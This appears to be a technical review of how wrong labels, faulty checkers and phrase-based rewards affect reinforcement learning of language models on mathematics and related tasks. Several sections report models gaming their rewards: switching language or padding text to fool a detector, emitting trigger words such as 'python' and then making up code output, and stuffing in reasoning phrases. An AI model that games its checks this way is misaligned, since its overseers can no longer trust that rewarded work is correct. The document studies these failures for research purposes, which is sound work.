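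Even the run with the label 4 ended 21 points above the untrained model. A gain over the starting score therefore does not show that the labels helped, since the entropy bonus or better presentation of answers could have produced it. It is fairer to compare against training that uses no information about the answers, such as training with a format reward.

### Active and inactive labels in larger sets

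Yang and colleagues compared active and inactive labels by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. The inactive labels were strings the model would hardly ever write. For active labels, they took wrong answers from the model's own rollouts during training, because a label chosen in advance does not reliably appear. If 400 questions have wrong labels and the model gives each of those labels half the time, then with eight rollouts per question, all 400 labels appear in only about one pass in five. Their method is therefore harsher than a real answer key, whose wrong entries may not match any rollout.

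The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge. The untrained model scored 24.8 on the mathematics benchmarks and 27.7 on the other tests.

| Wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other tests, inactive | Other tests, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
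| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

With 90% inactive labels, the model had only 80 usable problems but still gained more than 11 points in mathematics, whereas with 90% active labels it fell below its starting score. Between 30% and 70%, the two kinds of label differ by less than two points in mathematics, but active labels are clearly more harmful on the other tests. Lost data does not easily explain the drop from 44.5 to 38.7 under inactive labels, because 560 good problems remained and training on far fewer worked almost as well. Chance may play a part, since the table has only one score per setting.

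Early in training, accuracy rose about equally fast on correctly and wrongly labelled questions. Only later did the wrongly labelled ones fall behind. Yang and colleagues explain this by the parameters that all questions share: an update towards the correct answer to one question also helps with others. Their analysis gives a critical share of wrong labels,

$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma\,G_c}{\gamma\,G_c + G_n}$$

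where γ measures how strongly correct labels help on other questions, and G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages from correct and wrong labels. Below this share, the correct answer gains ground even on questions where the key is wrong. Inactive labels produce no advantages, so G_n is 0 and the critical share is 100%. If both kinds of label produce equally large advantages and γ is 0.5, it is one third. The result assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong label.

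If the model starts answering wrongly labelled questions correctly, its answers can be used to correct the key. Yang and colleagues replace a label when the model keeps giving the same majority answer and that answer's share of the rollouts is growing. This raised the mathematics average from 35.5 to 41.9 with 50% active labels, but only to 25.1 with 90%, which is about the untrained model's score.

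Relying on majority answers from the start is riskier. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that a model trained this way improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. The majority answers had been getting less accurate before the decline, as training reinforced the model's mistakes, which then became new labels. Performance stayed stable when the researchers masked the wrong majority answers and kept the correct ones, which is good evidence that the wrong labels caused the collapse.

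### An audit of the supposedly wrong labels

The best-known evidence that wrong labels do little harm comes from Shao and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own most common wrong answers as labels. The model gained 24.1 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 for correct labels and 13.8 for a format reward. Since the format reward contains no information about particular answers, the additional 10.3 points suggested that a model can learn something useful even from a wrong answer key. *Reasoning or Memorization?* uses the same type of label to test whether memorised benchmark problems explain such gains.

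The result is surprising because the model was initially more likely to give each of these labels than the correct answer, so they should have been especially harmful. The set was also supposed to contain no correct labels to counteract them.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of the labels were in fact correct. They first looked at 20 random examples and judged eight correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent expression.

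Zhu and Kang then audited the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, and a program compared the labels with these lists. GPT-5 then judged the labels that the program counted as wrong. Zhu and Kang checked 100 of its judgements by hand, improved its instructions where they found errors, and repeated this with a new sample. The final sample contained no errors, which puts GPT-5's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The audit removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems.

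The first sample and the full audit are hard to reconcile. If 16.4% of the labels were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time. Either the first sample was unusual or the audit missed some correct labels. If the audit missed some, the remaining key is slightly more accurate than Zhu and Kang assume, and their experiments understate the harm of training on a completely wrong one.

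### Training on the audited labels

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for three passes through the data. With the audited wrong labels, the model scored lower than with clean labels by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another American school competition. It also scored 1.2 to 5.6 points lower than with a format reward, whereas Shao and colleagues had found that wrong labels led to higher scores than format rewards.

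Random whole numbers as labels did much more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained score. Most random numbers are inactive labels, which leave the update to the few questions where a rollout happens to match. A single match among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of almost +4, for an answer that has nothing to do with the problem. This set also had almost no correct labels to guide training, while the set with 90% inactive labels in the experiment of Yang and colleagues still had 80.

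Zhu and Kang conclude that the hidden correct labels had inflated the earlier result, but that is probably only part of the explanation. In their runs, the average loss across five benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. If the loss grows steadily, making the last 16.4% of labels wrong adds only about 1.5 points. The loss on MATH-500 differed by 4 points between the two studies, from 5 points in Shao and colleagues' work to 9 points in Zhu and Kang's. The hidden labels could explain more of this difference if the last few correct labels matter most, as the sharp drop between 70% and 90% active labels in Yang and colleagues' experiment suggests. A run on the original labels with the same settings would help to settle this, but Zhu and Kang don't describe one.

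The length of training may also matter. With wrong labels, average performance peaked after about 200 steps and then declined, whereas with clean labels it rose until about step 600. At 64 questions per step, 200 steps are almost exactly one pass through the data, so the decline began when training started to repeat the same wrong labels, though the timing could be a coincidence.

Wrong labels also reduced the range of problems that the model could solve. Zhu and Kang found that, with more than one attempt per problem, its pass@k was up to 6.1 points below the untrained model's. With clean labels, pass@k was 4.6 to 16.6 points higher than in all the other conditions, including the untrained model. The format reward did not have the same effect, so the correct labels did more than make the model present its answers properly.

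Outputs were 5.2% to 23.9% shorter with wrong labels than with clean ones. On AIME, the average fell from 1,343 tokens to 932. Zhu and Kang take this as a sign of weaker reasoning, but length is only indirect evidence of quality. The wrong labels are answers the model already reached easily, so rewarding them could favour short solutions anyway. The average training reward was about two and a half times as high with wrong labels as with clean ones, which also shows how easily the model could match them.

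### Why changes to the algorithm did not help

Zhu and Kang tried five modified versions of GRPO on data with 50% wrong labels. None improved on ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all benchmarks, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than training on clean labels did. According to Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR*, a summary from the investment firm that sponsored the work, each version lost more than 5 points on at least one benchmark.

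The design of these methods explains much of the failure. DAPO and TIS discard groups of rollouts with equal rewards. This removes inactive labels, which had no effect on the update, and keeps active ones. The forward correction of Cai and colleagues was given the true noise rate, but it uses one fixed weight for accepted answers and another for rejected answers on every question. On a mislabelled question, the wrong answer is accepted and still gets the higher weight.

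A reward of 1 is the same whether the answer key is right or wrong, so a method needs other information to detect a bad label. Yang and colleagues replace labels using the answers the model converges on. Their method might still fail on Zhu and Kang's labels, where the model's most common answer was wrong from the start.

### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang also studied errors made by people. They used BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in plain English with database queries written in SQL. The reward was 1 if the model's query returned the same result as the reference query. One researcher corrected a random sample of 600 training examples, and a second checked the corrections. They found errors in 372 of the examples, or 62%.

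They trained five models on the original examples and on the corrected ones. The models had between 32 and 685 billion parameters and included Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, so the experiment was not limited to small Qwen models. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original examples. The test questions came from a separately corrected version of the benchmark, so errors in the test probably did not cause the difference. The forward correction did not reliably help here either, and models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected data.

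This is the paper's most practically relevant result, because the errors were not designed to match a model's own mistakes. But we can't tell from it how many of the human errors were active. Some of the loss may come from having fewer usable examples.

### Are random flips unrealistic?

Zhu and Kang also criticise the flip experiments of Lv and colleagues. They correctly report the gain at a flip rate of 40%, but wrongly attribute to Lv and colleagues the claim that clipping lets a model learn from random rewards with a loss of only 3%. That loss occurred at a flip rate of 40%, and training collapsed at 50%, where the rewards are uninformative. Lv and colleagues also did not credit clipping for the tolerance they found.

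Zhu and Kang's main objection is that practical checkers follow fixed rules, so their errors are not random. A rule-based checker does treat the same output the same way every time, but this matters only if the same error can recur. Lv and colleagues rarely repeated a question, so deciding in advance which rewards to flip would have changed very little.

Random flips are also unrealistic, because they don't depend on what the model writes. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers in unexpected forms, and errors on different rollouts for the same question tend to occur together. Their survey also cites findings that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a mathematics dataset, are wrong. Random flips are therefore a poor model of a bad answer key, but a key made entirely of the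 model's most common mistakes is also far from typical.

### Tolerance of up to 70% wrong labels

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reported a more optimistic result for some models. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, such as finding the largest island on a grid. They usually used 2,048 problems and kept only those the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. For a random share of these problems, they replaced the label with the model's most common wrong answer from 96 attempts.

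With up to 30% wrong labels, most models performed about as well as they did with clean training. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels. Performance declined starting at 50% wrong labels for Qwen on graph puzzles and for Llama on mathematics and science.

Rahman and colleagues connect these differences to saturation, the point at which the training reward reaches 99% of its maximum. They measured it in separate runs on eight correctly labelled mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated after 302 steps, by which point it had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated after 55 steps and had gained 10.8 points. In the runs with wrong labels, Llama's training reward in mathematics was almost the same whatever share of the labels was wrong, so it fitted wrong answers as easily as correct ones. Rahman and colleagues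 conclude that models which saturate quickly memorise answers instead of learning methods that carry over to new problems.

As evidence, they had a language model judge whether the steps in each correct solution supported its final answer. In mathematics, Llama's steps supported the answer much less often than Qwen's. Stronger evidence comes from an intervention in which they trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. After this preparation, the model improved even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Training on worked solutions without the extra pretraining was not enough.

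This experiment shows that preparation before reinforcement learning affects tolerance of wrong labels, since the model's architecture stayed the same. It is less clear that the speed of saturation is the reason, because saturation took only slightly longer in domains where Qwen tolerated wrong labels well (161 steps in science and 170 in mathematics for Qwen2.5-1.5B) than on graph puzzles, where it tolerated them poorly (about 150 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-7B).

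### Do the two studies conflict?

Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive, while Rahman and colleagues describe training as robust to it in some settings. Much of this difference comes from how they designed their experiments.

| | Zhu and Kang (mathematics) | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 12,769 | Usually 2,048 |
| Passes through the data | 3 | About 15 |
| Questions that get wrong labels | Those where the model's most common answer is wrong | A random choice of those the model sometimes solves |
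| Check that the labels are wrong | Program, language models and inspection by hand | Program |
| Highest share of wrong labels | 100% | Usually 90% |
| Emphasis of the comparison | Loss against clean labels | Gains kept after training |

A model can keep most of its gains and still score several points lower than it would with clean training, so both descriptions can be true of the same run. Rahman and colleagues' wrong labels are also weaker than Zhu and Kang's. If a model usually solves a question, its most common wrong answer might appear only once in 16 attempts, and would then turn up in about 40% of groups of eight rollouts. Zhu and Kang's wrong label starts out as the answer the model gives most often. Some of Rahman and colleagues' labels may also be correct, since their study relied on the type of automatic check that had let correct answers through as wrong labels in Shao and colleagues'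 dataset.

The number of correct labels left in the data probably matters most. With 70% of 2,048 labels wrong, about 600 correct ones remain. Rahman and colleagues also found that Qwen models learn nearly as much mathematics from eight problems as from 2,048. A well-prepared model may therefore tolerate 70% wrong labels because a few hundred correct ones are enough, so this tolerance does not show that the model learned anything from the wrong ones.

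Zhu and Kang find no safe level of wrong labels and measure a loss of 1.5 points at 10%, while Rahman and colleagues describe results with up to 30% wrong labels as close to those of clean training. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since a 1.5-point loss could easily count as close, and the two studies used different models and scoring methods.

### Errors that follow a rule

Unlike a wrong label, which affects one question, a faulty checker can make the same mistake on every question. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model can learn to trigger or avoid such a mistake in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct checker, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. No question appeared twice, so only the checker's rule was repeated.

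| Error built into the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formula marker | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the true value | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | Collapse |

Wrongly rejecting correct answers mostly slowed training, because the models found other ways to earn the reward. When the checker rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repeated English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. A model can't work around a checker that rejects every answer in a whole subject area, because it gets no useful signal there.

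Accepting wrong answers did more lasting damage. A checker that accepted approximate answers was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned the same reward, so the advantages disappeared and learning stopped. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for clean training.

The two words had such different effects because each brought a different habit with it. Models that learned to begin with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic. Models that learned to write "python" produced code and then made up its output, since they had no means of running it. Egashira and colleagues measure this connection by working out the advantages that a correct checker would give. If n outputs contain the trigger and their advantages are A₁ to Aₙ, the trigger's conditional advantage is the average

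$$C = \frac{A_1 + A_2 + \dots + A_n}{n}$$

In a group with true rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, a trigger has a conditional advantage of +1 if it appears only in the two correct outputs and −1 if it appears only in the two wrong ones.

They then tested various three-token trigger phrases, each in a separate training run. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive advantage usually led to a plateau. Rarer phrases with a positive advantage could also spread, because training reinforced them along with correct solutions. Those with a negative advantage tended to disappear before they did any harm.

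The checker's error rate at the start therefore predicted the result poorly. In another test, Egashira and colleagues accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward, yet the final accuracy was worse than with the full range, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided rule trained the models to overestimate or underestimate. Rad and colleagues' theory does not cover such errors.

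These were simple sums with deliberate errors, but similar failures occur with real checkers. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language model as judge in which 94.26% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Not every false positive has this effect. In another study they cite, incomplete tests for MBPP raised the training reward but left accuracy on new problems unchanged.

Occasionally using a correct checker can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues found that when they used one every ten steps, models that would otherwise have plateaued still improved, but later. Preventing collapse required one every two steps. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty checker then accepted every output, so only the steps with the correct checker changed the model.

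## Rewarding reasoning phrases instead of answers

A checker that accepts every output containing "Certainly" still rewards correct answers that lack the word. Lv and colleagues removed the answer check and rewarded outputs only for containing reasoning phrases, to test their idea that wrong solutions often contain reasoning worth rewarding. If they are right, rewarding signs of reasoning should work without checking the answer.

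### How the phrase reward scores an output

Lv and colleagues took the 40 phrases, a number they call somewhat arbitrary, from the outputs of their model trained on clean rewards. The phrases in their published code include some that put steps in order ("first,", "next,", "finally,"), signal conclusions ("thus", "therefore"), introduce a check or a new attempt ("wait", "let me check", "alternatively"), or mark failure ("not correct", "does not work").

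The code computes the reward as

$$R = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{m}{40} - \frac{d}{T}\Big)$$

where m is the number of listed phrases that occur in the output, T is the number of 20-word sequences in it, and d is the number of different 20-word sequences that occur more than once. The fraction d/T is the repetition penalty.

Suppose a question asks for the speed of a train that covers 120 km in 3 hours, and the model writes this:

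> First, I need to find the speed. We know that the train covers 120 km in 3 hours. Thus the speed is 120 ÷ 3 = 30 km/h. Wait, let me check: 30 × 3 = 120. Thus the answer is 30.

The correct answer is 40, and the solution's check is also wrong. The solution still gets a reward of 6 × 0.025 = 0.15, because it contains six listed phrases ("first,", "I need to", "we know that", "thus", "wait" and "let me check") and no repeated 20-word sequence. A one-line solution that gives 40 without any of the phrases gets 0. If the critic predicts 0.10 for both, PPO makes the wrong solution more likely and the correct one less likely.

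The paper's text describes a slightly different rule, in which each appearance of a phrase adds 0.025 and the total is capped at 1. The table compares the two rules, with the same repetition penalty for both.

| Output | Each phrase counts once (code) | Each appearance counts (text) |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong solution above | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| The same solution written out twice | 0 | 0 |
| A correct line with no listed phrase | 0 | 0 |
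| "We know that" 40 times | 0 | 0.97 |

Lv and colleagues say the penalty should prevent repetition of phrases such as "We know that". The rule in the text would do little to prevent this, because the formula counts each repeated sequence only once, however often it recurs. They do not report that their model exploited this gap, which suggests that the training run counted each phrase once, as the code does. But the code may not match the run exactly. Lv and colleagues present it as an example, it misspells one phrase, and it would not run as printed because it uses an undefined variable.

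### A high peak and then a decline

Qwen2.5-7B's peak of 70.21% on MATH-500 was less than six points below its peak with clean rewards, and the gaps on AIME 2024 and GPQA were also small. Performance declined later in training. Lv and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model kept re-examining its reasoning from different angles until it reached the length limit without giving an answer. The repetition penalty did not stop this because each pass used different wording. In an example they print, the model has already found the right answer but is still reasoning when the output ends.

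The phrase list probably encouraged this. At least nine of the 40 phrases express doubt or report a failed attempt. If each phrase counts once, a model that solves a problem at the first try can raise its reward only by adding phrases it has not yet used, including "try again" and "doesn't work". An outcome reward limits such behaviour, even with 40% flips, because finishing with a correct answer earns a higher reward on average, whereas the phrase reward does not depend on whether the output is finished.

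The decline therefore does not prove that the model lost its ability to solve the problems. One could check by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer, or by testing it with a higher limit, but Lv and colleagues describe neither test.

Reporting the peak score favours a run like this one, because the model trained with the phrase reward held that score only briefly, whereas a run that levels off ends close to its peak. Stopping training at the peak would require testing the model on problems with known answers, and the method is supposed to work without that correctness check.

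A peak is also the highest of several noisy measurements. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving each of the 30 AIME problems and attempts each problem once per test, its average score is 10%, but the best of ten such tests would average about 19%. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B also came close to its clean peak with the phrase reward, and its highest AIME peak of all the runs came from the phrase reward, ahead of clean rewards. This is weak evidence that phrases are a better reward than correct answers, since a lead of one or two problems could easily be luck.

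Lv and colleagues also tried the phrase reward on Llama 3.1 8B. They plot the result, but their discussion of Llama covers only its weak performance with clean rewards and its decline when rewards were flipped. Their claim that phrases can replace answers therefore rests on two models from one family.

### What the phrase list may carry over

Lv and colleagues call the phrase result direct evidence that reinforcement learning does not need to teach a model much new knowledge, because the reward contained no information about correctness. The reward did lack that information for individual questions, since a model cannot learn the answer to any problem from a list of 40 phrases.

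But the list came from a model trained with clean rewards for correct answers. A pretrained model may respond to a problem with a bare answer, a worked solution, some code or more questions of the same kind. Training on clean rewards had already reinforced the habits that succeed under this prompt and answer format, and the frequent phrases in the model's outputs reflect those habits. The experiment shows that a short list of phrases can convey much of the information about which habits succeed, but not that a model can find them without any check on its answers.

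Lv and colleagues note that the same phrases are also frequent in models trained with noisier rewards. The problem remains, because rewards with a flip rate below 50% still favour correct answers. A better test would use phrases from the untrained model, or only from solutions with wrong answers.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, come close to such a test without using reinforcement learning. They fixed the first two tokens of a base model's output and let the model write the rest. To choose these tokens without an answer key, they compared 20 openings that the model was already likely to produce and picked the one after which its sampled answers agreed most often. For OLMo3-7B, this was a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". It raised the score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained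 with reinforcement learning. Qwen3-14B went from 72% to 87% with an opening based on "Alright".

So a stock phrase can bring out much better reasoning in a base model, even when researchers choose it without looking at correct answers. This makes Lv and colleagues' result more plausible, since a reward that makes such phrases more common could have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues also found that ordinary training on correct answers raises the probability of their openings, from 0.14 to 0.65 for OLMo3-7B.

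But the position of the phrase matters. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the first or second paragraph of OLMo3-7B's solutions, the model scored 69% to 71%. When they inserted it at the third to sixth paragraph, the model scored 23% to 30%, below the 38% it scored without the insertion. Lv and colleagues gave the same reward wherever a phrase occurred, which might help explain why their model improved at first and later got worse, though the two studies used different phrases and models.

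### Missing comparisons and later work

Lv and colleagues would need runs with other rewards in the same set-up to show that reasoning phrases in particular caused the gain. Their closest comparison is the run with 50% flips, whose collapse suggests that updating the model in random directions was not enough to produce the gain. But they don't report a peak for that run, so the comparison is uneven.

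A reward for 40 unrelated phrases would be an obvious control. If the names of colours worked as well as "therefore", the explanation based on reasoning would fail. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for a late stage of OLMo3-7B's pretraining and repeated that stage. With "Chicken" as the fixed opening, the model then scored 37.2% on MATH-500, close to the 38.3% it scored with "Okay". After the same training on unedited data, the "Chicken" opening gave 2.4%. A word thus brings out reasoning because of the texts it appeared in during training, and its meaning is not essential, so the names of colours would probably fail.

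A model would easily learn to produce the unrelated words. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes training models with a fake reward for the word "absolutely". Models that reason before answering learned to use the word sooner than models that do not, but both eventually used it in nearly every output. The experiment tested how readily models exploit a reward, which is a separate question from whether their mathematics changed.

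A format reward is the more important missing control. Unreadable answers may account for part of Qwen2.5-7B's low starting score, and a model that learns to write orderly worked solutions may also start putting its answers where the prompt asks for them. The phrase reward could then raise the score by tens of points without improving the model's mathematics. Formatting can change quickly. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), formatting changes came first, and about 86% of the total strengthening of the model's internal features occurred within 50 steps. The early peak under the phrase reward fits this pattern. If a model trained with a format reward in the same set-up also reached 70%, the phrases would have added nothing beyond better formatting.

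One could also reward length alone. Wang and colleagues found openings that made OLMo3-7B write about twice as much as the "Okay" opening did, but the model scored lower with them than with no fixed opening. Longer outputs are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, although this result again comes from a different method.

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the phrase-only run. Later work uses similar rewards but ties them to some measure of success. *OPERA* (2026) rewards a step that contains a reflection keyword only if the step also makes a reference response more probable under the model. Each further success adds less reward, to discourage needlessly long reasoning. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares 50 automatically generated reward functions. The best one rewards reasoning spread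 over several lines, regardless of the answer. However, it was added to three basic rewards that already gave strong information about correctness, and the paper attributes its success partly to this.

### Phrases as a supplement to a reward model

Lv and colleagues later used the phrase reward to supplement reward models that were 85%, 75% or 65% accurate, in experiments on requests for help and advice. The requests came from HelpSteer3, an Nvidia dataset of about 40,000 requests, each with two responses that people had compared for helpfulness. During 200 steps of training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote out its thoughts before its final response, and the reward model scored only the response.

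To compare two trained models, the researchers gave both the same 200 requests. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, judged each pair of responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. The result is a net win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins minus the share it loses. Three graduate students also judged the responses. They called fewer ties than GPT-4o but reached similar overall results, and their agreement with one another was moderate to substantial.

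The model trained with the 65% reward model trailed the one trained with the 85% reward model by 25 points. Lv and colleagues then changed the reward for low-scoring responses. If the reward model's score s was below 0.5, they replaced it with

$$s' = s + 0.1\,R$$

where R is the phrase reward for the written thoughts. For instance, if a response scores 0.45 and the thoughts contain 12 listed phrases, R is 0.3 and the new score is 0.48. Scores of 0.5 or more stay as they are. With this bonus, the deficit of the 65% reward model shrank from 25 points to 8. The bonus also helped with the 85% reward model, and the largest net win over training without it was 30 points. None of these runs collapsed from overthinking, presumably because the phrases could add at most 0.1 and the response itself still had to score well.

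With 200 requests, a net win rate has a standard error of about 5 to 7 points, depending on the number of ties. A 30-point win is far too large to result from chance in which requests were chosen. The remaining 8-point deficit and the 4-point lead of the 85% reward model over the 75% one are much less certain.

Lv and colleagues describe the bonus as calibration, a way to raise the scores of good responses that the reward model underrates. But the bonus goes to every low-scoring output with the right phrases, including those that deserve a low score. They accept this, arguing that bad responses can also contain valuable reasoning.

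A simpler explanation is that the bonus directly rewards the model for writing thoughts. The reward model is not given the thoughts, so without the bonus they are rewarded only indirectly. This fits the results for Qwen2.5-3B. When it trained with the original reward models, its outputs first grew and then shrank to a few tokens, but with the bonus it kept reasoning. If the responses improved because the model thought more, a bonus for the length of the thoughts might have worked just as well. GPT-4o and the students also judged how informative and complete the responses were, which could favour the more detailed responses that the bonus seems to encourage.

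The choice of the weight 0.1 is also puzzling. With a weight of 1, Lv and colleagues found that responses were on average about as long as in training without the bonus. They then tried smaller weights and kept 0.1 because it made responses much longer. One would expect a bonus ten times as large to have more effect, and they don't explain why it had less.

### Training on wrong solutions with useful habits

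In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied checking itself rather than phrases such as "let me check", which are only a sign of it. They trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models had similarly low scores at first, but after 250 steps of PPO with an answer check, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

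Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviours in the outputs: checking results, backtracking from a failed attempt, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. To test whether this caused the difference, they had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that showed chosen behaviours. They trained Llama briefly on these examples, a step they call priming, and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

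Primed Llama did about as well as Qwen, even when all the priming examples ended in wrong answers. Llama stayed at 30% to 35% when primed with an empty chain of reasoning or with meaningless filler as long as the real examples. These controls make it unlikely that additional text alone caused the improvement, and the phrase experiment has none like them.

Gandhi and colleagues also tried ordinary mathematical text in place of Countdown solutions. They continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of web pages, chosen because they contained the four behaviours and rewritten as questions with reasoning and answers. After reinforcement learning, this version also matched Qwen. A version trained on the same amount of text with few of these behaviours improved little.

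This result is stronger evidence than the phrase experiment that reasoning habits matter, but it does not show that correctness is unnecessary. The wrong solutions appeared only in the priming stage, and every model then trained on rewards for correct answers. A wrong Countdown solution can also contain a lot of correct work, such as accurate sums and justified decisions to give up on an attempt.

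Rewarding correct answers also determined which habits the model kept. When Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. Training on a phrase list could not have separated them this way, because the list is fixed in advance. Qwen also dropped some of the wording as it trained. At first it commented on failed attempts, for example that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Later it tried one combination after another without comment until it found the right one. A phrase reward would have discouraged this change, since the model was doing the same search in fewer words.

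### Demonstrations with errors and missing phrases

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, directly tested whether such words matter. They took 4,618 long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, damaged them in various ways, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate them, using no rewards. The table gives average scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

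| Demonstrations | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 56.7% |
| Correct and unchanged | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |
| 67% of steps replaced by steps from other solutions | 52.0% |

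Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution matters far more than the content of its steps. Training on solutions with wrong answers instead of correct ones lowered the average score by only 3.2 points. That is still a third of the 9.6 points gained from correct demonstrations, so correctness may have some value. But the small differences are unreliable. Removing 20% of the keywords lowered the score by 4.0 points, while removing 50% lowered it by only 0.4. Two of the four benchmarks have just 30 and 40 problems, so a few answers can shift the average by a couple of points. The drop from rearranging steps is too large to be explained by these small samples. Content clearly matters at some point, since the model failed almost completely when every digit was random.

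Keywords were neither necessary nor sufficient for improving the model's score. A model trained on demonstrations without keywords kept about two thirds of the gain. When 67% of the steps were deleted from the demonstrations, the model used keywords 45 times as often as before training but scored lower. After training on shuffled steps, it began more than 92% of its responses with words like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

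Several later studies also find that demonstrations with wrong answers can be useful. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares 25,778 incorrect solutions with 22,222 correct ones and finds that the incorrect ones provide most of the gain. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), training on 1,000 unfiltered solutions gave 50.0% on AIME 2025, against 43.3% for training on only the 421 correct ones. But the difference may not be due to correctness alone, because filtering also cut the set by more than half and removed many of the long solutions to hard problems.

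It is less clear why wrong demonstrations help. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that a model can learn more from wrong solutions written by a language model than from correct ones written by people. The suggested reason is that text by a similar model is closer to what the trained model would write. This would also apply to the results of Li and colleagues, whose demonstrations came from a model by the same company as the one they trained.

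The importance of structure also varies. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that deleting 10% of the steps at random did little harm to demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1, which often proposes several ideas in a row, but much more to those from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose steps depend more closely on each other. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), models performed about as well when the reasoning in their training examples had nothing to do with the problem. Li and colleagues did find harm when they inserted steps from other solutions, but they trained a capable model that had existing habits to lose, whereas the models in *Beyond Semantics* learned a formal task from scratch.

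Li and colleagues' finding that keywords hardly matter is compatible with the success of the phrase reward. In their experiment, the demonstrations supplied the whole solution, so the model could learn the order of the steps with or without the keywords. The phrase reward supplies no solutions and can only favour some of the model's own outputs over others. If outputs with many of the phrases also tend to be well organised, rewarding the phrases will favour good organisation too. This stops working once the model learns to add phrases without a reason, as Qwen2.5-7B eventually did. The reward then keeps rising while the score falls.

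## Rewards assigned by coin toss

A reward assigned by coin toss favours no output over another, unlike the phrase reward, which does not depend on the answer but still favours some outputs. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, coin-toss rewards still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

Each training step used 64 competition problems with 16 rollouts each, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Scores rose more slowly with coin-toss rewards than with the other corrupted rewards. Coin-toss rewards raised the AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, every reward except the correct one changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

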